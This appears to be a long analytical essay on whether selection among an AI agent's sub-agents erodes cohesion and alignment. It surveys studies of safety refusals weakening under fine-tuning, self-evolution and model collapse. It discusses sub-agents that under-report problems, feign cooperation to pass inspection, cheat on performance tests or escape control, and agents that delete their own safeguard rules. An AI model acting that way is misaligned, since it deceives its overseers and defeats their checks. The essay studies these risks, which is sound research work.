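An agent without rivals may still run millions of sub-agents, which could compete with one another. Natural selection among them would need the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: variation, differences in reproduction that depend on that variation, and inheritance.

Suppose an agent runs a million inspection programs, some of which have learned to report fewer problems. If the agent mistakes fewer reports for good work and copies those programs more often, lax inspection will spread, even though no program aims at it. In a population that large, even a tiny advantage in copying would be enough for it to spread.

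Populations can meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees. *The Selfish Machine* uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations by, for example, how accurately their members copy themselves and how much their members' success depends on their own features. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because some spread faster than others but they don't mutate.

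Sub-agents could also be a marginal case. Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers borrow improvements from one another and sometimes replace a design instead of adjusting it. Both practices weaken natural selection, because a successful system may have successors that inherit little from it. Sub-agents that constantly exchanged what they had learned would have similarly mixed lines of descent, although bad habits could spread through the same exchanges.

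### Who decides which sub-agents multiply

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have much more control and have produced many gentle and obedient breeds by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced those instead.

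An agent that decides which of its sub-agents to copy is like a breeder. Its sub-agents would "go feral", in Boudry and Friederich's terms, if they began to copy themselves without its supervision. Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would submit to blind selection when they could plan their own development. An agent without rivals would be especially free to plan, because no competitor could rush it.

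However, control over copying is only as good as the test used to decide what to copy. Plant breeders have sometimes produced poisonous potatoes because they could not see which genes they were selecting. A sub-agent that understood the test might also pretend to be cooperative. Boudry and Friederich reply that a sub-agent would have to be selfish already to pretend in this way. For selection to explain that selfishness, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers taking effective action against it. With the inspection programs, this buildup could begin without any pretence, since the agent would mistake the growing number of missed problems for an improvement.

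### How large organisations lose control of their members

Human organisations may show how parts come to work against the whole. In a small company, a senior post is worth little if the company fails, and colleagues soon notice somebody who does no work. As the company grows, its survival depends less on any one member, and careers depend more on winning internal contests. Even selfless managers have to win these contests to get the company to adopt good policies. Similarly, a Roman emperor could reasonably fear a successful general more than the Goths, because losing a remote province might hardly affect him, while a popular general could march on Rome.

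Monitoring also becomes harder. Ten people form 45 pairs, but 1,000 people form 499,500, far too many for everyone to monitor everyone else. A hierarchy needs fewer links, but information has to pass through several layers. If each manager supervises ten people and each layer passes on 90 per cent of the important information, about 73 per cent reaches the top of an organisation with 1,000 workers, and 53 per cent reaches the top of one with a million.

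A simple calculation separates the effects of size and monitoring. Suppose that a member of a group of N can take one unit of resources for itself, which costs the group three units, shared equally. The member's net gain is 1 − 3/N. If the group detects a theft with probability d and then imposes a penalty of ten units, stealing pays when

1 − 3/N > 10d.

A detection rate of 7 per cent is enough to deter theft in a group of ten, and about 10 per cent is enough in a group of any size. Growth beyond ten members therefore makes theft only slightly more tempting. But if growth also reduces the detection rate from 50 to 5 per cent, theft becomes profitable.

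Those who put their own interests first then become more common, because they win promotions, appoint allies and set an example for others. Some end up in charge of the monitoring. Because this takes time, the organisation may first outgrow the size it can sustain once they are common. It may then collapse instead of settling at a sustainable size, much as a prey population can crash when its predators multiply after a delay.

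This account is informal and does not establish how often organisations decline in this way. The decline it describes also begins with growth rather than the loss of rivals, although rivals may destroy a weakened organisation before it decays further. When the account is applied to an AI, its most doubtful assumption is that the members have interests of their own. Employees have salaries, ambitions and families whatever their company wants, but a sub-agent has separate interests only if its design, training or experience gives it some.

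### Alignment as internal policing

An agent could try to build aligned sub-agents, which would pursue only its goals. They could still be very diverse. A liver cell is more specialised than a typical bacterium, but it cannot live independently of the body. Sub-agents might likewise be unable to own resources, set their own objectives or control how they are updated.

Alignment would then serve much of the purpose that policing serves in a body. Successful alignment removes the differences in goals that selection could act on, while inspection only makes cheating less rewarding. Aligned sub-agents could also carry out the inspections.

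Alignment is much less certain to last over very long times and distances. Delay alone seems unlikely to break up an agent within the solar system, since light reaches the outer planets in hours and empires in the age of sail held together even though messages took months. But parts near other stars would have to act for years without instructions, and the expansion of the universe could eventually put some parts permanently out of contact. Alignment might have to last for billions of years without correction, and nobody knows whether it could. Parts that diverged after losing contact would also be more like separate agents than competing parts of one agent.

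An agent might even want some of its sub-agents to diverge, since identical sub-agents tend to make the same discoveries. It could let them develop their own ideas for a long time and then reabsorb them. But selection could also act on the differences that make them useful for exploration.

### Superorganisms made of copied minds

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to keep copies of a whole brain emulation from diverging. A whole brain emulation is software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

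Such a group could save an emulation in its most productive state, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the group could save a new version after an emulation had learned what the job required. It could also test a saved mind exhaustively for loyalty, staff a police force with copies of it, and replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values.

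Regular replacement leaves little time for differences to build up. Suppose each of a million running copies has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of becoming a cheater. After ten years without replacement, about 84,000 will have become cheaters, even if none of them multiplies. If the group replaces every copy once a day at staggered times, it will contain about 12 cheaters at any moment, and none will last more than a day. A cheater can then start a lineage only if some of its copies escape replacement.

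Shulman also describes how copying could make selection very strong. The group could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning to cheat on the performance test, and cheating always earns the top score. In a round of 1,000 copies, there is then a 63 per cent chance that a cheater becomes the template and the whole next generation inherits the cheating.

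Shulman warns that fierce competition could force superorganisms to adopt changes that raise productivity but risk insanity or altered values. A superorganism without rivals could test each template for much longer before using it, which could reduce the danger.

In Shulman's account of how superorganisms arise, emulations that accept deletion could work more productively in an unregulated market and displace those that don't. Competition between lineages therefore favours willingness to accept deletion, a costly cooperative trait. If one superorganism eliminated all its rivals, that competition would end, but its saved minds would not lose the trait through disuse. The trait could disappear only if the superorganism changed the saved files or used different ones.

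Robin Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on short-lived copies of a single mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind that keeps all their skills, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If the group keeps the specialists, their values may diverge as they adapt, and detecting this could take a lot of resources. Hanson also notes that in both species and human organisations, there is less agreement on values at larger scales.

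These are strong objections to the claim that superorganisms would outcompete everyone else. They matter less for an agent with no competitors, because it could accept slower innovation in return for cohesion. It might still want specialists for its own purposes, and would then have to monitor them.

### Whether selection resumes when a lone agent stagnates

The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) disputes the idea that a highly intelligent system is likely to keep a trivial goal, such as making paperclips. One objection is that an AI with such a goal might defeat its rivals and then prevent any further change. The essay replies that even a lone agent would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully model, so it would still be under pressure to become more intelligent.

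In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested that a singleton might not be so hard to sustain, because the largest fairly coherent organisations seem to have controlled a growing share of the Earth's resources. If a stable singleton formed before anyone spread into space, it might also find fairly similar conditions wherever it went.

The essay accepted that an agency might come to control its whole domain, but compared it to Rome and the British Empire, which had dominated smaller worlds. The British Empire was intensely inventive, then stagnated and dissolved, and its parts kept competing. The essay concluded that a lone agent must keep increasing its intelligence and its control of matter, or it will stagnate and break up, and selection will resume among its parts.

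Empires are weak evidence for this. They had outside rivals, and their subjects had children, loyalties and ambitions that no government had designed. It is also unclear whether competition among an empire's parts caused its break-up or followed it. An agent could stop improving and still control all copying, in which case stagnation alone would not restart selection.

A narrower claim is more plausible, that parts that seek power may gradually gain control of whatever the agent leaves unregulated, even if each gain is small. The danger then depends more on how many decisions the agent leaves to its parts than on whether it is still becoming more intelligent. The essay also lists outcomes that would count against its view, including self-modifying systems that preserve arbitrary goals and a singleton that locks in a narrow goal before selection can act.

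### A model of alignment after its support ends

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages of AI systems that compete for resources. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on serving humans, while a self-directed instance spends all of its resources on copying itself. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment. Humans at first restrict the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed, but this control later ends.

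Suppose that humans afterwards help all instances equally. Alignment then has a cost but no compensating advantage. If breakdowns that affect a whole lineage are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls over M generations by a factor of about

(1 − c)^M.

With a cost of 5 per cent, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to 0.95^50, or about 0.077, of its initial value over 50 AI generations, which in this example fit into one human generation. The decline can be hard to notice at first. If there are initially 99 aligned instances for every self-directed one, 88 per cent of all instances are still aligned after 50 generations, but only 37 per cent are after 100.

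Alignment can persist if human help continues to favour it. Let s be the probability that humans help an aligned instance, and 1 − s the probability that they help a self-directed one. Suppose the help in normal times is worth a fraction B of what a self-directed instance would otherwise earn. Selection favours full alignment if

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c.

With a cost of 5 per cent and an s of 0.9, the reward must be at least 6.25 per cent.

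Partial alignment can persist even if humans give no such rewards, because it works as insurance. A single breakdown can disable a whole lineage, and humans may then restore mainly the instances that have served them. Let p be the probability of a breakdown per generation and h a lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by the human capacity to restore it. The share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

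p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1),

with results below zero counted as zero and results above one counted as one. The table uses a cost of 5 per cent and a 2 per cent chance of a breakdown.

| Probability of helping an aligned instance (s) | Capacity for self-restoration (h) | Share of aligned behaviour favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 40 per cent |
| 0.9 | 0 | 28 per cent |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 per cent |
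| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

These shares assume that instances of the same lineage choose independently. If they all act alike, as copies of one program might, selection favours either full alignment or none, unless the two are exactly tied.

In the model, alignment can decline slowly. In three sets of simulations where humans favoured aligned instances when restoring them, the average aligned share during the first human generation was at least 87 per cent. The long-run shares were only 20 to 48 per cent, but populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to them. If every instance is fully aligned when control ends, alignment lasts until a less aligned type appears, because selection has no alternative to favour before then.

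While control lasts, harsh penalties can favour sub-agents that merely look cooperative. In Lo and Zhao's example, serving humans reduces a sub-agent's copies by 10 per cent, appearing to serve them by 15 per cent, and escaping control by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. Genuine compliance is the most successful strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an offender's copies. Open self-direction does better if the penalty is weaker. Stronger penalties harm misjudged compliant instances so much that convincing pretence becomes the better strategy.

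The model contains many competing lineages, not one agent, and Lo and Zhao present its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. To apply it within a single agent, we would have to replace the lineages with types of sub-agent, and replace human control and help with the centre's decisions about which sub-agents to copy. Losing outside rivals would not end the centre's support for cooperative sub-agents. Cooperation would start to erode as it does in the model only if the centre stopped favouring these sub-agents, could no longer recognise them, or lost control of copying.

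### Which designs leave room for selection

Selection among an agent's parts is most limited when the parts are identical copies that the agent regularly resets. If a copy begins to cheat, a reset soon replaces it with a fresh copy of the original file. Selection can then act mainly when the agent chooses a new file to copy, so the agent can concentrate its checks on that choice. The copies may still all share a fault, which can cause harm even without competition among them.

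Sub-agents that learn and persist can develop lasting differences. If the agent never copies them or passes on what they have learned, they may diverge without selection. If it copies the most successful ones, selection favours whatever traits score well on the agent's measure of success, which may include hiding mistakes. The agent can reduce this risk by testing for cooperation separately from performance, or by starting new sub-agents from an older, well-tested version. Starting from an older version loses some of what the other sub-agents have learned.

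Sub-agents that control resources leave the most room for competition, especially if they can spend those resources on copying themselves. They can then multiply without the centre's approval, and those that put more into their own growth will make up an increasing share of the whole. A part's share can also grow without copying. Suppose an agent has 100 equal divisions, and one of them grows 1 per cent faster each year than the rest by diverting resources to itself. After about 460 years it will be as large as all the others combined, which is a short time for an agent that might last for millions of years.

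The centre could prevent this by giving every division the same budget each year, regardless of what it had accumulated, much as the fish farmer takes the same number of fish from every tank. A division that diverted resources would lose its gains at the next allocation, but an unusually productive division could not expand either. An agent without rivals could more easily accept this inefficiency, provided its divisions were not already powerful enough to refuse the new budget.

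## What happens to safety behaviour in AI models when training stops maintaining it

No AI without rivals exists, so nobody can observe whether one would keep its cohesion mechanisms. The nearest available test uses current language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests and then often train further on something else, such as mathematics. If the later training neither rewards nor punishes refusing, this resembles relaxed selection, because the training that produced the refusals has stopped while the model continues to change.

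The analogy between training and natural selection is limited. Training adjusts one set of parameters instead of choosing among competing individuals, and the current reward directs each adjustment, whereas mutations are random. A model also doesn't change at all unless someone trains it. But the same parameters serve many abilities, so an adjustment that improves one can damage another, much as mutations that helped Lenski's bacteria grow on glucose may have impaired their use of other foods. Because these models lose a training signal rather than rivals, experiments on them can test whether a trait lasts only while something maintains it, but not whether competition maintains it.

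### Harmless training that weakens refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, could make a model less safe even if the examples contained nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in two open models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, after training on mathematics problems, sentiment labelling or code. It treats this loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones.

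De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, measured how much of a trained behaviour survives further training. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to adopt a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to misbehave in its own interest. They trained both on harmless instructions paired with Qwen's own answers, and tracked how often the models chose murder or exfiltration (smuggling something out without permission) in test scenarios. At its worst point, the version trained only on example responses had lost 88 per cent of its improvement. The version trained first on documents about the philosophy had lost 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between them is more reliable than their exact sizes.

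*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that a model whose behaviour has reversed can keep traces of its earlier training that make the earlier behaviour easy to restore. Evaluators who test only behaviour can therefore mistake a suppressed tendency for one that is gone.

### Agents that train themselves

Some agents now improve themselves by inventing their own training tasks or by keeping notes on what worked. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that wrote strategy notes for itself over three rounds of programming tasks. With these notes, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4 per cent. Its parameters had not changed, so deleting the notes should restore the original behaviour. Models whose parameters were changed by training on data they generated themselves also became less safe.

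*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families through 500 steps of self-training. The models refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests at first and about 70 to 75 per cent at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, after which the rate levelled off. This is some evidence against the idea that every unmaintained behaviour decays completely, though 500 steps is a short time.

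The decline in safety behaviour may be closer to selection against refusing than to decay from disuse. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless experience, and identified experience of carrying out tasks as a main cause. Learning to finish every task conflicts with refusing some of them. *SEABench* (2026) cautions that the earlier work compared agents before and after self-evolution without establishing that self-evolution caused the individual failures.

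### Model collapse as genetic drift

Model collapse, the decline of generative models that learn from the output of earlier models, is a better match for genetic drift. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) recounts that in the original work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), rare kinds of output disappeared first and quality fell later.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the mathematics for a simple model that reproduces words at the frequencies it has seen. If a word has frequency p and the next generation learns from M words, the chance that the word is missing from the sample is

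(1 − p)^M.

Riis demonstrated the process on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using samples of 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per generation. A word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would be missing from about 30 per cent of such samples. If each generation learned only from the one before, the word would have about an 81 per cent chance of being permanently lost within ten generations. A word that occurs once in 1,000 tokens would almost certainly survive.

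Like neutral mutations, rare words face no selection, and their expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. Riis shows that this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already drawn the connection. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that real learners follow the same process with a measurable bias added, and compares verified real data to immigrants entering a population.

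Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoid collapse if each generation adds its output to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found a slow decline when each generation learned from a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), later theoretical work showed that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

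Fresh data also helps. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model remained stable when 90 per cent of each generation's data was fresh. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) holds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Some of this disagreement arises because researchers define collapse differently. Replacing all fresh data with synthetic data is clearly dangerous, but how much synthetic data is safe depends on the model and on what counts as a loss.

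An agent with no rivals could avoid this kind of drift by keeping exact copies of its original data. But it might be more exposed if it relied on only one model. Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed body of text among different numbers of models and found that collapse was faster with fewer models.

Some filters can also counteract drift. In Riis's model, publication rules that reward quality or correctness preserve structure that unfiltered copying would lose. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that filtering by narrow internal criteria removes diversity instead.

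### The claim that isolated AI societies always become unsafe

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain isolated from people and stay safe all at once. They represent safety as an ideal probability distribution over all possible texts, π*, which gives safe texts nearly all the probability. In round t, the texts from which the agents learn follow another distribution, Pₜ. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

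D = Σ π*(z) × log(π*(z) / Pₜ(z)),

where the sum runs over every text z. It is zero if the distributions match, and it grows if the agents rarely produce texts that the standard calls for.

In each round the agents generate N texts, may filter them, and then retrain to make those texts more probable. The society is isolated if its next state depends only on its present state and chance, with no further information from π*. It follows that

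I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

where Θₜ stands for the agents' parameters and I, the mutual information, measures how much those parameters reveal about the safety standard.

The inequality implies only that this information cannot grow, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it inevitably decays. An isolated society that also stored an exact copy of its original parameters would indefinitely keep all the information they held about the standard. Keeping this information also does not ensure that agents follow the standard, since agents that did the exact opposite of what it required would still carry full information about it.

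To derive the decay, Wang and colleagues also assume that retraining will on average reduce a safe region's probability when none of the N sampled texts falls in or near it. A region with a probability of 1/N is missing from about 37 per cent of sets of N texts, so they infer that safe regions tend systematically to be lost.

This inference leaves out the other 63 per cent of rounds. Under simple resampling, the region's average share in those rounds is about 1.6/N, just enough to offset the rounds in which it is missing. Particular regions can still disappear permanently, which increases the divergence. But the total share of safe texts need not fall unless something else lowers it, such as a reward that favours unsafe texts.

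The divergence also counts lost variety as lost safety. A society that ended up repeating one harmless sentence would be very far from π* without endangering anyone. The formal result is therefore milder than the paper's subtitle, which describes safety as "always vanishing". Under that result, isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation once parts of the safe region have become rare enough.

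Wang and colleagues also measured two closed systems built on the model Qwen3-8B over 20 rounds each. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions.

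Both systems became easier to attack and less truthful. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The memory system's resistance to attack declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply. The decline is evidence against assuming that safety persists without maintenance, but it only weakly supports the theory, because rewards and accumulated errors could have caused it without any loss through finite sampling. The harmfulness score was also high from the start, so the agents had little resistance to lose.

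The paper's examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, include an invented religion and a thread about destroying civilisation. Selected threads like these cannot show how fast safety behaviour declines.

Among other remedies, Wang and colleagues propose regularly comparing the agents with the original model and rolling back harmful changes. A society could do this with a stored copy and still meet their definition of isolation.

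### When trained behaviour persists

Unrelated training does not always weaken safety. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Their analysis treats a model as choosing among patterns of response. Training multiplies the weight of a pattern by w = e^(g/β), where g is the pattern's success rate and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The share of safe responses then changes by

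Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where s is the chance that a pattern gives a safe response and E[w] is the average weight. This has the same form as the between-group term in the Price equation, with weight in place of offspring.

In this analysis, safety declines only if unsafe behaviour helps to earn the reward. For example, if 90 per cent of responses follow safe patterns and β is 0.1, that share stays at 90 per cent when safe and unsafe patterns succeed equally often. It falls to 77 per cent when unsafe patterns succeed 60 per cent of the time and safe ones 50 per cent.

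Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on five collections of harmful prompts and found that training on mathematics and code maintained or improved safety. But their formula leaves out side effects because it treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real network the parameters used to solve equations also help produce refusals. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on coding tasks the models had invented themselves. In their own training runs, Cho and colleagues used a fixed set of mathematics problems and stopped early, which may have limited the side effects.

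In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, then trained both on reasoning tasks without any safety training. The models still differed on questions close to the documents, but not consistently in conversation or agent tasks. The documents may never have affected behaviour in those settings, so the lack of a consistent difference there isn't clear evidence of decay. Behaviour improved during the reasoning training on all but one of the conversation tests.

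A little maintenance may be enough to preserve safety behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning to traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better than a comparable model on 44 of 53 independent tests, and deteriorated less when it was later trained to give harmful medical advice. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) also found that alignment gains lasted through reinforcement learning, but this training rewarded harmlessness, so it was still helping to maintain them.

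Replaying old examples greatly reduces the loss of safety behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) trained small networks with human feedback, then rewarded them only for completing tasks. Networks that learned only from their newest experience went from breaking rules less than 0.7 per cent of the time to 99.9 per cent within 500 generations. A network that kept replaying all its past experience broke them about 12 per cent of the time after 3,000 generations. Replay also preserves rule-breaking. When a network with full replay started with 2,000 generations of task-only reward, it still broke rules about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 generations of human feedback.

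The timing of replay also matters. De la Fuente and Conmy preserved general ability and the trained behaviour by mixing harmless examples into the training from the start. When they added the same kind of examples afterwards, general ability recovered but the trained behaviour weakened.

Trained behaviour therefore seems most likely to persist if the new reward doesn't conflict with it, if training keeps the model close to its starting point, or if the training data still includes some of the old examples. An agent that controlled its own training could arrange all three conditions, provided it still aimed to preserve the behaviour.

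### From safety behaviour to cohesion

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) is the closest experiment to a loss of cohesion mechanisms. It studied overlapping safeguards in agents that edit their own written instructions. One agent had four rules against using another person's login details, and either of two of those rules was enough on its own. In most of the 411 runs, the researchers proposed deleting one rule per round, and a gate decided whether to accept the change by testing the old and new versions on a batch of tasks. As long as another rule still blocked the harm, these tests gave almost no sign that a deletion mattered.

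So and colleagues distinguish drift from selection. If a rule barely reduces performance, a gate that accepts any apparent improvement will often let its deletion through by chance. Such a gate accepted 48 per cent of proposed deletions, while one that required a statistically significant improvement accepted 4 per cent.

If a rule prevents the agent from completing some tasks, deleting it brings a real gain, so even the stricter gate accepts the deletion. Larger batches then make deletion more likely because they reveal smaller gains, just as selection can act on smaller fitness differences in larger populations. In a second environment, where one rule reduced task success by 15 percentage points, all six agents stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks but lost protection with batches of 40.

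The table gives results for the nearly free rules, with six runs per gate. The original agent could lose any one rule and stay protected, but losing two could expose it.

| What the gate required | Runs that lost protection | Average number of further deletions needed to expose the agent | Misuse after a switch to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any apparent improvement | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48 per cent |
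| The same, plus a check for present harm | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21 per cent |
| The same, plus protection with any one rule removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4 per cent |
| A statistically significant improvement | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4 per cent |

Checking for present harm kept the agents safe for the time being but did not preserve their redundant safeguards, which mattered once a weaker model had to follow the remaining rules. Freezing the text of the safety rules also worked, although an agent can still add other instructions that undermine them. Because the researchers proposed most of the deletions themselves, the experiment shows which deletions a check allows, not how often agents would discard safeguards on their own.

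Results about refusals apply only partly to cohesion among an agent's parts. Refusing protects people outside the agent, so a model can stop refusing without getting worse at its work. But if an agent's parts began to divert resources, the agent would perform worse, so training on overall performance would favour cohesion. Such training would do least to maintain policing that rarely catches a cheating part, because this policing adds nothing to measured performance until a part cheats. Ordinary training might therefore erode the policing, as it can erode refusals.

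Wang and colleagues studied groups of agents, but they measured refusals and truthfulness, not whether the agents policed or exploited one another. A direct test would be to train a group to detect cheaters, continue its training for a long time without any cheaters, and then reintroduce them.
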